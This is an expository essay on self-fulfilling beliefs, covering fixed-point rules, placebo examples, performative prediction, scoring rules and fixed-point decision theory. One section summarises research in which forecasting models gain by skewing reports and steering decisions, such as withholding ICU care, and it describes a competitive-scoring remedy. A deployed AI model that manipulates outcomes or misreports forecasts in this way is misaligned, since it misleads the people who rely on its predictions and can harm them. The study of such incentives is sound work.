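# When Wishful Thinking Works: How to Choose Among Beliefs That Make Themselves True

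## What should you believe when believing something can make it true?

Most beliefs, such as an opinion about tomorrow's weather, don't affect what they are about, so it makes sense to match them to the evidence as closely as possible. But some beliefs influence whether they turn out to be true. A nervous speaker who expects to stumble is more likely to stumble, and a bank may fail just because its depositors expect it to. For these beliefs, the advice to match the evidence is incomplete, because the facts depend partly on the belief, and several different beliefs might each turn out true if someone held them.

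Philosophers usually treat belief as a matter of degree. They call a degree of belief a credence and express it as a probability between 0 and 1, so a credence of 0.7 in rain means being 70% confident that it will rain. Credences are calibrated when they match the true probabilities, so it rains on about 70% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Textbook theories of rational belief mostly treat the believer as an observer whose beliefs don't affect the world. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its thinking can affect what it predicts. Every person is an embedded agent, though for most questions the effect is too small to matter.

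In *When wishful thinking works*, posted on LessWrong on 1 September 2018, Alex Mennen (2018) proposes that if several beliefs would each be accurate once held, an embedded agent should hold the one with the best expected outcome. The agent's wishes only break ties among accurate beliefs. Mennen credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant in the post's opening line. Readers sometimes attribute it to Abram Demski, who came to it later and built it into a decision theory called FixDT in 2023.

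### The response map

Suppose an agent must choose a credence p in a proposition, and the chance that the proposition is true depends on p. The response map f gives the chance f(p) that results from holding p. A credence is accurate once held exactly when f(p) = p, and mathematicians call such a p a fixed point.

In one of Mennen's examples, f(p) = 1 − p, where p is the agent's credence in an event and f(p) is the event's true chance given that credence. This would happen if a contrary friend brought the event about with probability 1 − p. A credence of 0.9, for example, would make the true chance 0.1. The two are equal only at 1/2, so that is the only option for an agent who wants to be calibrated.

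If the friend brings the event about with whatever probability the agent believes, so that f(p) = p, then every credence is accurate. Gathering more evidence can't help the agent choose one, because there is no fact about the chance until the agent settles on a credence. But a calibrated agent can still predict outcomes badly. An agent with credence 1/2 has the chance exactly right and is still surprised half the time, while an agent at 0 or 1 is never surprised. Under squared error, the expected loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 1/2 and zero at 0 or 1. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor whose forecasts influence outcomes can pass a demanding calibration test and still have the largest expected loss of any available predictor.

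The claim "my credence in this is below 1/2" poses a worse problem, because no credence in it is a fixed point. An agent with credence 0.4 makes the claim true, so the credence should have been 1, while an agent with credence 0.5 or more makes it false, so the credence should have been 0. In general, f(p) is 1 for every p below 1/2 and 0 for every other p, so f(p) never equals p.

The jump causes the problem. If f is continuous, meaning that small changes in credence make only small changes in the true probability, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. For one proposition, we can see why by plotting f in a square, with credence along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. Credence and probability are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The graph of f starts on the left edge at or above the diagonal, because the diagonal is at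 zero there. It ends on the right edge at or below the diagonal, because the diagonal is at one there. Since the graph is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that meeting point is a fixed point.

With several propositions, the agent needs a joint distribution, usually written μ, which gives a probability to every combination of truth and falsity. Two propositions have four combinations, and the possible sets of four probabilities summing to 1 form a solid tetrahedron. The crossing argument no longer applies, so we need Brouwer's theorem, which states that any continuous map from such a solid shape into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem doesn't show how to find that point or limit how many there are.

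When there are many fixed points, Mennen writes, "whichever fixed point you decide to believe ends up being correct". The best-fixed-point rule is to hold the μ with the highest expected utility among all those with f(μ) = μ. Utility measures how much the agent values each outcome, and μ itself supplies the probabilities. Since μ is accurate once held, the agent's estimate of how well things will go is accurate too, so the rule involves no self-deception.

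### Repairing the jump

Mennen also offers a repair for discontinuous maps, which the claim about being below 1/2 illustrates. Its response map has the value 1 for credences below 1/2 and 0 for credences of 1/2 or more. The first step is to close the graph by adding the points it approaches without reaching. Here that adds the point at credence 1/2 and height 1, so 1/2 now has two values, 0 and 1. The second step is to take the convex hull, which fills in everything between those values, so 1/2 is sent to the whole interval from 0 to 1. The graph now has a vertical segment at credence 1/2, which crosses the diagonal at height 1/2. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to maps like this one, which send a point to a set of points. If the sets are convex and non-empty and the graph is closed, some point belongs to its own set.

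That does not yet make 1/2 an accurate credence, because the claim is false if the agent holds exactly 1/2. So Mennen adds a small random error, unknown to the agent, which leaves the credence slightly above or below 1/2. If the credence lands below 1/2 half the time, the claim is true half the time, and "about one-half" is right. The error must be distributed to suit the claim. For "my credence in this is below 0.3", it would have to put the credence below 0.3 three times in ten. The credence is accurate only on average over the narrow band, not at any single point in it. At 0.499, for example, the original claim is certainly true. Mennen calls the results pseudo-fixed points and would choose among them by expected utility as before.

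The idea of deliberately blurred self-knowledge comes from "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, because it could then form the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". The paper shows that a language can contain a symbol P for its own subjective probabilities, provided that it describes them only to within some margin, however small. This result came out of a workshop run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls it a "loophole". Whenever P(φ) lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, the system is certain that it does, but it is never certain of the exact value. For example, it assigns probability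 0.3 to the sentence "P of this sentence is below 0.3". It is certain that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but uncertain whether it is below 0.3.

The proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to show that such a P exists, but not how to compute one. Mennen borrows the proof's infinitesimal error and mentions logical induction, a later theory of reasoning under limited computation, as a source of a small but finite error. The borrowed idea doesn't quite match Mennen's setup, because Mennen's agent is unsure of its own utility function, while the logic paper's construction blurs the agent's probabilities, and the example above is resolved by blurring probabilities.

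### A placebo the patient knows to be a placebo

Mennen illustrates the rule with a patient whose ailment a placebo can cure. The pill works even if the patient knows it is a placebo, as long as the patient believes it will work. Mennen argues that the patient may as well believe this, and will then be right and get better.

The post gives no numbers, so here is an invented map. Let p be the patient's credence in a cure, and let the chance of a cure be

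f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³).

The curve is S-shaped, so the chance of a cure rises steeply with confidence in the middle but changes little near either end.

| Patient's credence in a cure | Resulting chance of a cure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 |
| 0.854 | 0.854 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

Setting f(p) = p gives a cubic equation with three solutions, 1/2 and (1 ± √0.5)/2, or about 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. A gloomy patient at 0.146 and a hopeful one at 0.854 are both perfectly calibrated. If a cure is worth 1 and no cure is worth 0, expected utility at a fixed point is p, so the rule picks 0.854. The bottom row shows that a patient who was certain of a cure would do better still, at 0.90, but would be wrong about the odds. The next section discusses whether that is a reason to reject the rule.

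The invented example requires belief to have a large effect on recovery. Between the lowest and highest fixed points, the patient's credence rises by about 71 percentage points, so the chance of a cure must rise by the same amount. In any map with two fixed points, the chance of the outcome must change by as much as the credence does between them. Suppose instead that total confidence raised the chance of recovery only from 0.3 to 0.5, along the line f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p. That would be a respectable placebo effect, but the map has only one fixed point, at 0.375, so the patient would have no other self-fulfilling credence to choose.

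Real trials of open-label placebos, which participants are told are placebos, support the weaker half of the story. Buergler, Sezer and colleagues (2023), in *The roles of expectation, comparator, administration route, and population*, pooled the trials in a network meta-analysis, a method that compares several treatments at once. They found that open-label placebos could be beneficial compared with no treatment, both in 25 trials with 2,006 patients and in 12 trials with 1,015 participants from nonclinical populations. Schaefer, Liedtke and Enge (2025), in *Roles of administration route, expectation, and belief in placebos*, list irritable bowel syndrome, chronic back pain, migraine and cancer-related fatigue among the conditions with reported effects. Comparisons against no treatment call for a little caution, since participants know whether they received a pill and many of these outcomes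 are self-reported.

It is less clear that expectation causes the relief, as Mennen's example requires. If unconscious conditioning caused it instead, the patient's credence would have no effect and f would be flat. The findings are mixed. In *Open-Label-Placebos can reduce pain, but not indigestion during gluten challenge*, a 2025 trial, patients with fibromyalgia who expected more from the open placebo had less pain, though the encouraging instructions produced only a trend towards higher expectations. In *The impact of pharmaceutical form and simulated side effects*, a 2023 trial with highly stressed students, symptoms improved most in a group that used an active placebo nasal spray, yet the groups did not differ in their reported expectations. *Open-label placebo treatment does not enhance cognitive abilities in healthy volunteers*, also from 2023, lists the importance of strong positive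 expectations for open placebos as a question researchers still have to investigate. The evidence makes it plausible that belief sometimes helps, but it falls far short of establishing a curve steep enough to have two accurate credences on it.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies and public predictions

Sociologists and economists knew about beliefs of this kind long before 2018. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave them their name and the standard example. In 1932, a rumour spreads that the fictitious Last National Bank, which is sound, is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton's other examples include a student so convinced of failing an exam that he worries instead of studying. In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming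 true.

The response map for the bank has two accurate beliefs, one that the bank is sound and one that it will fail. But no depositor can choose between them, because one person's credence hardly affects the outcome. Merton also doubted that people could simply drop a damaging belief. He thought the way out of the circle was to abandon the original definition of the situation, but that for deep-rooted beliefs this is "no simple act of the will".

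Mennen's agent also differs from Merton's subjects in understanding how the belief makes itself true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the outset, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is happening. They think their belief reflects reality when the belief has created that reality. Mennen's patient knows exactly how the pill works, so by Biggs's definition this is not a self-fulfilling prophecy. It looks more like Biggs's contrasting case of driving on the left in Britain, where each driver does so because the others do and understands this.

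A closer precedent for the mathematics is the worry, which Oskar Morgenstern had raised by 1928, that publishing an economic forecast makes it false. If an economist forecasts a low price for wheat and farmers believe it, they plant something else, and the resulting shortage pushes the price up. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year about election polls, argued that this need not happen, because a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a published forecast of P leads to an actual price of 9 − P/2. A forecast of 4 then produces a price of 7, and a forecast of 8 produces a price of 5, but a forecast of 6 produces a price of 6 and so comes true.

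*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out the general argument. If R is the function from the published prediction to the outcome, a correct public prediction is a fixed point of R, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists whenever R is continuous and the quantity stays within fixed bounds. Simon's argument for a single quantity is that the graph of R must cross the diagonal, where the outcome equals the prediction. The 1954 papers were meant to show that at least one correct prediction exists. Garrabrant's idea adds what to do when there are several.

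Economists continued to debate the result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. Most recently, Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, accepts the logic of the 1954 theorem but challenges its assumptions, and concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases.

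For ordinary, predictable reactions, that disagreement is mostly about continuity. Harel's example is a mayoral election with ten voters, where a candidate's share can only move in steps of ten percentage points. Suppose voters favour the underdog, so that any forecast up to 50% yields 60% and any higher forecast yields 50%. No forecast comes true, but forecasts of 50% and 60% each miss by only one vote. Among 100,000 voters, one vote is a thousandth of a percentage point, so if reactions are otherwise smooth, the failure doesn't matter in practice. Harel's other example is harder to dismiss. Shops charge $39.99 because demand drops at $40, and that drop does not shrink as the market grows.

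Even so, a jump doesn't always rule out a correct prediction because, as Harel grants, continuity is sufficient for one to exist but not necessary. The direction of the reaction also matters. Suppose the forecast is of a single bounded quantity that can take any value in its range. If a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, another theorem of Tarski's guarantees a fixed point even if the map jumps. For such a quantity, jumps can rule out a correct prediction only if people react against the forecast, so that raising it sometimes lowers the outcome.

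Some people set out to prove the forecaster wrong. Harel imagines wheat growers under price controls who deliberately produce less than the official economist predicted, taking a loss now to discredit the controls. If they act after seeing the forecast and can choose any outcome, no forecast is correct. Grunberg and Modigliani had already conceded this, comparing it to matching coins against an opponent who has seen your coin, but they thought the case empirically unimportant. With probabilities, the problem is the same as with the claim about being below 1/2, because the opponent makes the event happen whenever the published figure is under one-half and prevents it otherwise. Mennen's small error helps only a little here. Over many rounds, forecasts near one-half would match an event that happens about half the time, but the opponent, who sees each forecast, would know every time which way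 it was wrong. If the opponent's own reading of the forecast were noisy, the map from forecast to probability would become continuous and there would again be an exact fixed point.

Harel's remaining case is creativity, which continuity does not explain. A physicist correctly judges that no existing technology can stop an asteroid and predicts a collision in 100 days, and the announcement spurs an engineer to invent something that can. Harel thinks nobody could have foreseen the invention, so the reaction function cannot be defined and the theorem does not apply. That seems too strong if the forecast can be a probability. Some credence in a collision, perhaps 0.6, could well be accurate once published, but the physicist has no way of finding out what it is.

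The same trouble affects cases without inventors. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster of 1954 has to know the whole reaction function, including how much the public will believe the forecast, so forecasters may never learn the correct prediction even when one exists. Mennen's patient likewise has to know the curve to prefer 0.854 to 0.146.

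## Why not hold an inaccurate belief if it pays better?

On the placebo map, a patient who follows the best-fixed-point rule has a 0.854 chance of a cure. A patient who was certain of being cured would have a 0.90 chance, even though that belief would be inaccurate. If we use consequences to choose among accurate beliefs, why not use them to choose among all beliefs?

Mennen raises this objection in the 2018 post and answers that nobody can choose a belief this way. To choose certainty for its effects, the patient must work out that certainty gives a 0.90 chance of a cure, and must act on that figure. But then the patient's real credence is 0.90, and the chance of a cure depends on the real credence. On the placebo map, a credence of 0.90 gives a chance of 0.878. A patient who sees this has a credence of 0.878, which gives 0.867, and the same reasoning continues down to 0.854, where the credence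 equals the chance it produces. Only a patient who doesn't follow this reasoning through can get the extra 4.6 percentage points from certainty.

This reply assumes that one credence both guides the patient's choice and drives the body's response, but different mental states may play these two roles. Suppose recovery depends on a gut feeling of confidence, which the patient can build up with pep talks while privately putting the chance of recovery at 0.90. This patient gets the benefit and keeps an accurate estimate. A defender of the rule can say that the gut feeling is then not a credence, and that building it up is just another treatment, like exercise. That seems right, but it means the rule applies to fewer mental states.

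The reply also doesn't cover beliefs that someone else induces. A doctor who knows the curve can tell a trusting patient that the pill always works. The patient becomes certain and has a 0.90 chance of being cured. Reflection doesn't then lower the patient's credence, because the patient has never seen the curve.

On the placebo map the doctor's lie gains little, but on other maps an inaccurate belief can gain much more. Suppose the chance of a cure is 0.1 for every credence up to 0.9, then climbs in a straight line to 0.9 at full certainty. The only accurate credence is 0.1. A patient who is certain of a cure has a 90% chance of recovering, compared with 10% for a patient whose credence is accurate, so it is hard to deny that certainty would be good for the patient. Mennen's argument shows only that a patient who knows the map can't become certain by deliberating. The rule makes more sense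 as advice to someone who knows the map and is deciding what to think than as a ranking of which beliefs are good to have.

### Rewarding accuracy does not guarantee it

Whether a patient who cared only about accuracy would end up at a fixed point depends on how we measure accuracy. The standard measure is a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Without that assumption, forecasters can expect a better score from a report that doesn't match their beliefs.

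Take the quadratic score, which penalises a forecast by the squared distance between the credence and the outcome, counting a cure as 1 and no cure as 0. If the patient's credence is p and the true chance is f(p), the expected penalty is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

On the right-hand side, the first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is and the second measures how far the credence is from the true chance. When the forecast can't influence the outcome, the forecaster can reduce only the second term, and honesty brings it to zero. A forecaster with influence can also reduce the first term by making the outcome more predictable.

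At the fixed point of 0.854, the expected penalty is 0.125, all of it from unpredictability. At a credence of 0.97, the true chance of recovery is 0.90, so the patient is overconfident by seven percentage points. This overconfidence adds 0.005 to the penalty, but the part from unpredictability falls to 0.092, for a total of 0.097, which is about the lowest available. Because the penalty curve is symmetrical, a credence of 0.03 does equally well, with a true chance of 0.10. A patient who cared only about minimizing the penalty would therefore hold an inaccurate credence and be indifferent between probable recovery and probable illness.

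*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) proves that when forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring report is normally inaccurate. This holds even for strictly proper scoring rules, under which honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence. For any such rule and any credence strictly between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a response map on which that credence is the only fixed point and yet some other report scores better. The construction starts from a map on which every credence comes true. The expected score of an accurate forecast is a bowl-shaped function of the credence, so some other credence scores higher than the chosen one. The map is then tilted very slightly towards the chosen credence. Every other credence becomes slightly inaccurate, but the scores barely change, so the better-scoring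 report is still better. The paper also shows that if a smooth response map is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that a best report strictly between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point is zero.

The best-scoring report is inaccurate even for the modest line from the previous section, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p. The line's fixed point is 0.375, but the report with the best quadratic score is 1/3, where the true chance is about 0.367. This gap between report and true chance is small because the forecaster has little influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no event and the quadratic score, the gap is at most the slope of the response map at the best report times that report's distance from 1/2. Here the bound is 0.2 × 1/6, or about 0.033, which exactly equals the gap. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear maps, the distance between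 the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

A cleverer scoring rule can help, up to a point. If the event has two possible outcomes and the slope of the map has a known limit, some proper rule brings the best report arbitrarily close to the true chance. Such rules are impractical because the stakes must vary exponentially along the scale. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for precision near 2/3 but only a few cents for the same precision near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Chan (2022) had earlier shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper rules can reward manipulation of a yes-or-no event, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in that model.

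Nor does a good scoring rule pick the right fixed point. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. The rules that force near-accuracy still favour either the highest or the lowest of these, and the depositors' losses have no effect on which. (Training methods that ignore the forecast's own influence can also settle on fixed points, as a later section explains.)

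### Setting forecasters against each other

Many forecasts affect the world only because someone acts on them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a remedy for these cases. Its example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast is accurate for these patients, because any forecast up to 70% leads to a 90% risk and any higher one leads to a 20% risk. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without the extra care.

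The first step is to ask for two conditional forecasts, one of the risk of death with extra care and one of the risk without it. But a single forecaster still has a reason to mislead. Death is easier to predict when its probability is 90% than when it is 20%, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating the risk with extra care and getting the unit to withhold that care.

The second step is to use at least two forecasters and score each on their accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An easier prediction then helps all forecasters equally, so none of them gains by steering the decision. The unit also acts on the most favourable forecast. If one forecaster claims that treated patients usually die, another can report the true rate of 20%, get the patient treated and score higher for accuracy.

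Hudson proves that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under this scheme, and that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the option they would have chosen if they had known the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can do so. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In the basic scheme, forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest only about the option the decision maker takes.

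Hudson tested the idea in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, models became very accurate about the chosen action because they steered the choice towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions fell sharply, and the user's gains levelled off. With zero-sum training, accuracy and the user's gains both kept rising. Competition between two slightly different versions of one model also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster than training without the incentive to manipulate. But because the competitors were versions of the same model, the experiments provide little evidence about rivals with very different information, which Hudson leaves to future work.

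A placebo patient could learn the response map by asking such forecasters for the chance of a cure at each credence. The patient would still have to choose between the credence that gives the highest chance of a cure and the highest credence that matches the chance it produces.

### Greaves's three cases

Some philosophers hold that accuracy is the fundamental good of belief, and that rules of rational belief are good ways to achieve it. Hilary Greaves challenged this view in "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013) with cases in which beliefs affect the facts.

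In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers employees who lack confidence, so if her credence that she will get a promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Promotion has the same structure as the contrary friend case in the previous section, and Leap has the same structure as the obliging friend case.

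The Imps case is harder. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If she has credence 1, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. If she has credence 0, all ten will certainly come out, so she can be exactly right about them while being wrong about the child she sees. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe". Under the quadratic score, the total penalty is 1 if she takes the bribe, and the expected penalty is 2.5 if she refuses it.

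Greaves compared several epistemic decision theories, which treat credences as options and evaluate them by their accuracy. An evidential theory rates a credence by the accuracy the agent should expect on learning that they hold it. A causal theory rates it by the accuracy that adopting it would bring about. A deliberational theory repeats the causal calculation as the agent's opinions shift, until they settle. The theories can give different answers when a credence is a sign of something it doesn't cause, or when the agent is unsure what it causes. Alice, Bob and Emily know exactly how their credences affect the chances, so all three theories give the same answers in their cases.

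| Case | Best choice for accuracy (quadratic score) | Credences that are accurate once held |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | Any credence |
| Imps | 0 for the visible child, 1 for each of the others | 1 for the visible child, 1/2 for each of the others |

Most people judge that Emily should refuse the bribe, but Greaves concluded that no epistemic decision theory seems able to give that verdict in cases of this kind. The fixed-point requirement gives it easily, because the visible child is there whatever Emily believes. The response map therefore assigns probability 1 to the child's presence for every possible set of credences, and a set of credences can be a fixed point only if it does the same. Each child in the summerhouse then has a 1/2 chance of coming out, so 1/2 is the accurate credence. Even if the bribe were larger, with a thousand children in the summerhouse,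 disbelieving in the visible child would not be a fixed point.

Greaves could object that this rule assumes Emily should refuse the offer. It requires accuracy about each proposition before counting any benefits, and doesn't explain why one plain fact should outweigh ten others. Mennen's argument partly explains this. To understand the offer, Emily must recognise that there is a child in front of her, so she can't accept it just by deciding to.

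Konek and Levinstein explain this more fully in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, where they distinguish the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. Actions are good when they make the world fit our aims, while beliefs are good when they fit the world. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes.

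If Emily wanted only accuracy, her best act would be to adopt credence 0 that the child is there. But building the Large Hadron Collider may also produce a lot of accuracy, and nobody is epistemically irrational for failing to build it. Konek and Levinstein therefore judge epistemic rationality by an agent's states, not by their acts. An agent is epistemically irrational if, given their evidence, they ought to regard some other set of credences as more accurate than their own. Emily would be in that position with credence 0, because she has conclusive evidence that the child is there.

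Their test permits exactly the fixed points in all three cases. It also applies to a version of Promotion in which the boss promotes Alice if and only if her credence is below 1/2. This is the jumping map from the previous section, which has no fixed point. Mennen tries to repair such maps by adding a small random error, whereas Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice has no rational credence and blame her unfortunate circumstances.

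For the placebo patient, their view separates two questions that Mennen's reply treats as one. Certainty would be epistemically irrational for a patient who knew the curve, because a credence of 0.90 would be more accurate. But bringing about that certainty could be practically rational for a patient who had a way to do it. This distinction accounts for the doctor's lie better than Mennen's claim that choosing such a belief is impossible.

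But their test doesn't rank the states it permits. Bob may rationally be certain that he will clear the chasm or certain that he will fall into it. Under the best-fixed-point rule, he should be certain of clearing it if he wants to live.

### Believing what would be best if true

On Mennen's account, Bob "may as well" be optimistic. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, goes further. He argues that in self-fulfilling cases we ought to decide what to believe by asking which belief would be best if true, and that failing to do this is an epistemic mistake, not just a missed opportunity.

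In Antill's main example, an eccentric millionaire promises you a million dollars on the sole condition that you believe you are going to be rich. You will be right whether you believe it or disbelieve it, so Antill argues that your evidence gives you no reason to do one rather than the other.

To break the tie, Antill distinguishes two kinds of reason. A pragmatic reason shows that it would be good to have the belief, while an optimistic reason shows that it would be good for the belief to be true. An offer of money to believe that pigs can fly is a pragmatic reason, which has no bearing on whether they can. Antill thinks that pragmatic reasons cannot justify beliefs, and so rejects David Velleman's view that people with self-fulfilling beliefs have an "epistemic freedom" to expect whatever they want. Optimistic reasons are different because the believer controls what happens, and so can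 work out what will be true by deciding what should be. For example, a teacher whose expectations determine how the class performs ought to expect good results, because they would be good for the students.

The best-fixed-point rule often leads to the same choice, but it covers more cases. Antill counts a belief as self-fulfilling only if holding it is enough to make it true. The hopeful placebo patient's belief doesn't qualify, because at a credence of 0.854 there is still about a 15% chance of no cure.

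The two views can also conflict. Suppose someone offers the placebo patient a prize for holding the gloomy credence of 0.146. If the prize is valuable enough, the gloomy fixed point has the higher expected utility, so the best-fixed-point rule recommends it. In Antill's terms the prize is a pragmatic reason, since it doesn't show that staying ill would be good. The millionaire example hides this difference because the money is both the reward for the belief and what the belief is about.

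Evidentialists, who hold that only evidence can justify a belief, can deny that there is a tie to break. Their best argument comes from Paul Grice, who in 1971 considered a trip to London that will happen only if he accepts that he will go. Adequate evidence that he will go would have to include the fact that he accepts it. He can't come to accept it based on that evidence, because the evidence doesn't exist until he has accepted it. In the same way, before you make up your mind about the millionaire's offer, you don't believe that you will be rich. Your evidence therefore indicates that no money is coming, so you should believe that you won't be rich.

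The argument also works on the placebo map. A patient whose credence in a cure starts at 0.3 has evidence that the chance is 0.27. Lowering the credence to 0.27 reduces the chance to 0.24, and continuing to follow the evidence leads down to 0.146. So the evidence does determine a fixed point, given the patient's starting credence, regardless of what the patient wants.

Antill replies that Grice's argument treats deliberation as a function that takes in the beliefs you start with and produces a new one. The millionaire cares about the belief you end up with, which you can't know in advance. You can't discover it by looking inward either because, as Gareth Evans observed, we find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true. But whether you will be rich depends on whether you believe it, which depends on whether you judge that you will be. Antill concludes from this circularity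 that the evidence doesn't support belief, disbelief or even suspended judgement.

Antill is right that the starting point isn't decisive. A patient who starts at 0.3 and knows the curve also knows that 0.854 would be accurate if they came to believe it. But an evidentialist can accept that the evidence doesn't settle which belief to adopt and conclude that no belief is justified, rather than choose the optimistic one. There may also be ordinary evidence about where the deliberation will end. A patient who has always ended up pessimistic has good inductive grounds for expecting to end up at 0.146 again. It is a further question whether the patient may ignore that record because the conclusion is still up to them. The same question arises when people predict their own decisions.

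## Are actions just beliefs that make themselves true?

Suppose someone can take either a $5 note or a $10 note from a table and cares only about the money. Theories of choice usually treat the person's prediction about which note they will take as a by-product of the decision. In the 2018 post, Mennen suggests that an agent could instead settle on a belief about what it will do and then act accordingly.

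For an agent like this, every credence about its own action is a fixed point. If its credence that it will take the $10 is p, it takes the $10 with probability p, so f(p) = p, as for Bob at the chasm. Its expected payoff is 10p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 5p, which is highest at p = 1. Under the best-fixed-point rule, the agent should therefore be certain that it will take the $10, and this certainty makes it do so. The same reasoning works for any number of actions. The expected utility of a mixture of actions is a weighted average of their expected utilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Picking the best fixed point therefore gives the same result as the traditional rule of taking the action with the highest expected utility.

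The two rules agree because the outcome here depends only on which note the agent takes. They can disagree if the belief itself has effects, for example because other people can detect it and respond.

### Demski's FixDT

In *FixDT*, Demski (2023) builds a decision theory on this idea. The name, short for "fixed-point decision theory", comes from Garrabrant. Demski credits the ideas to Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, himself, Daniel Hermann, TJ, Sahil and Martin Soto, in roughly that order.

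Demski starts with the Harry Potter books, where travellers can reach a magical railway platform only if they believe they can pass through a wall. A standard agent starts with a prior, a single probability distribution over what might happen. If its prior doesn't include faith in the platform, the agent can't reach it. A FixDT agent instead starts with a belief function b, where b(μ) is the distribution the agent thinks would be true if it held the distribution μ. The epistemic constraint requires the agent to settle on a fixed point, where b(μ) = μ. The instrumental constraint requires it to choose the fixed point with the highest expected utility.

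This is the best-fixed-point rule with b in place of f. Since f describes how the world responds and b is only the agent's model of that response, a FixDT agent can satisfy both constraints and still be badly calibrated. If a credence of 0.9 in a cure is self-fulfilling under b, but the pill does nothing and the true chance is 0.3 whatever the patient thinks, the patient can wrongly settle on 0.9.

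Demski requires b to be continuous so that a fixed point exists. For the claim "my credence in this is below 1/2", b must fall steeply near 1/2 instead of jumping, and it has a fixed point within that fall. Demski regards the continuity requirement as a limit on the agent's knowledge of itself, so the imprecision is in the agent's self-model, whereas Mennen's repair puts it in the credence.

An ordinary prior is the special case in which b is constant, because the agent thinks its beliefs make no difference. A constant function has only one fixed point, so the agent has no choice to make. Mixtures of constant functions behave like ordinary averages. If the chance of rain is 0.2 under one hypothesis and 0.6 under another, an agent that weights them equally has credence 0.4 in rain.

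Other belief functions can express partial information, and mixing them can combine it. In Demski's example, one belief function contains only the information that event X₁ has probability 1/5. Given any μ, it adjusts the probability of X₁ to 1/5 and changes everything else as little as possible. Another contains only the information that X₁ = X₂, so it rules out every case where one event happens without the other. If μ gives probability 1/5 to both events happening and 4/5 to neither happening, both functions leave it unchanged, so it is a fixed point of their mixture, whatever the weights. The weights matter only when hypotheses conflict, as with the rain.

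There are exceptions to Demski's claim that a mixture of these two functions has no fixed points that break either constraint. Suppose the weights are equal, and μ gives probability 1/10 to X₁ happening alone and 9/10 to neither event happening. The first function raises the 1/10 to 1/5, the second lowers it to 0, and the average is 1/10 again. This fixed point breaks both constraints, and an agent that wanted X₁ not to happen would prefer it to the correct one. Such fixed points arise only if μ gives probability 0 to the outcome where both events happen or to the outcome where neither does, so an agent that gives each of these outcomes some probability avoids them.

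### A motor that responds to a credence

So far the agent still makes two decisions, first choosing its probabilities and then using them to choose an action. Demski merges the two by connecting the robot's motor directly to the robot's credence that the motor will turn on. The motor might turn on with that probability, or only when the credence is above some threshold. If the threshold is 1/2, credences of 0 and 1 are both fixed points, and the robot turns the motor on by choosing to believe that it will turn on.

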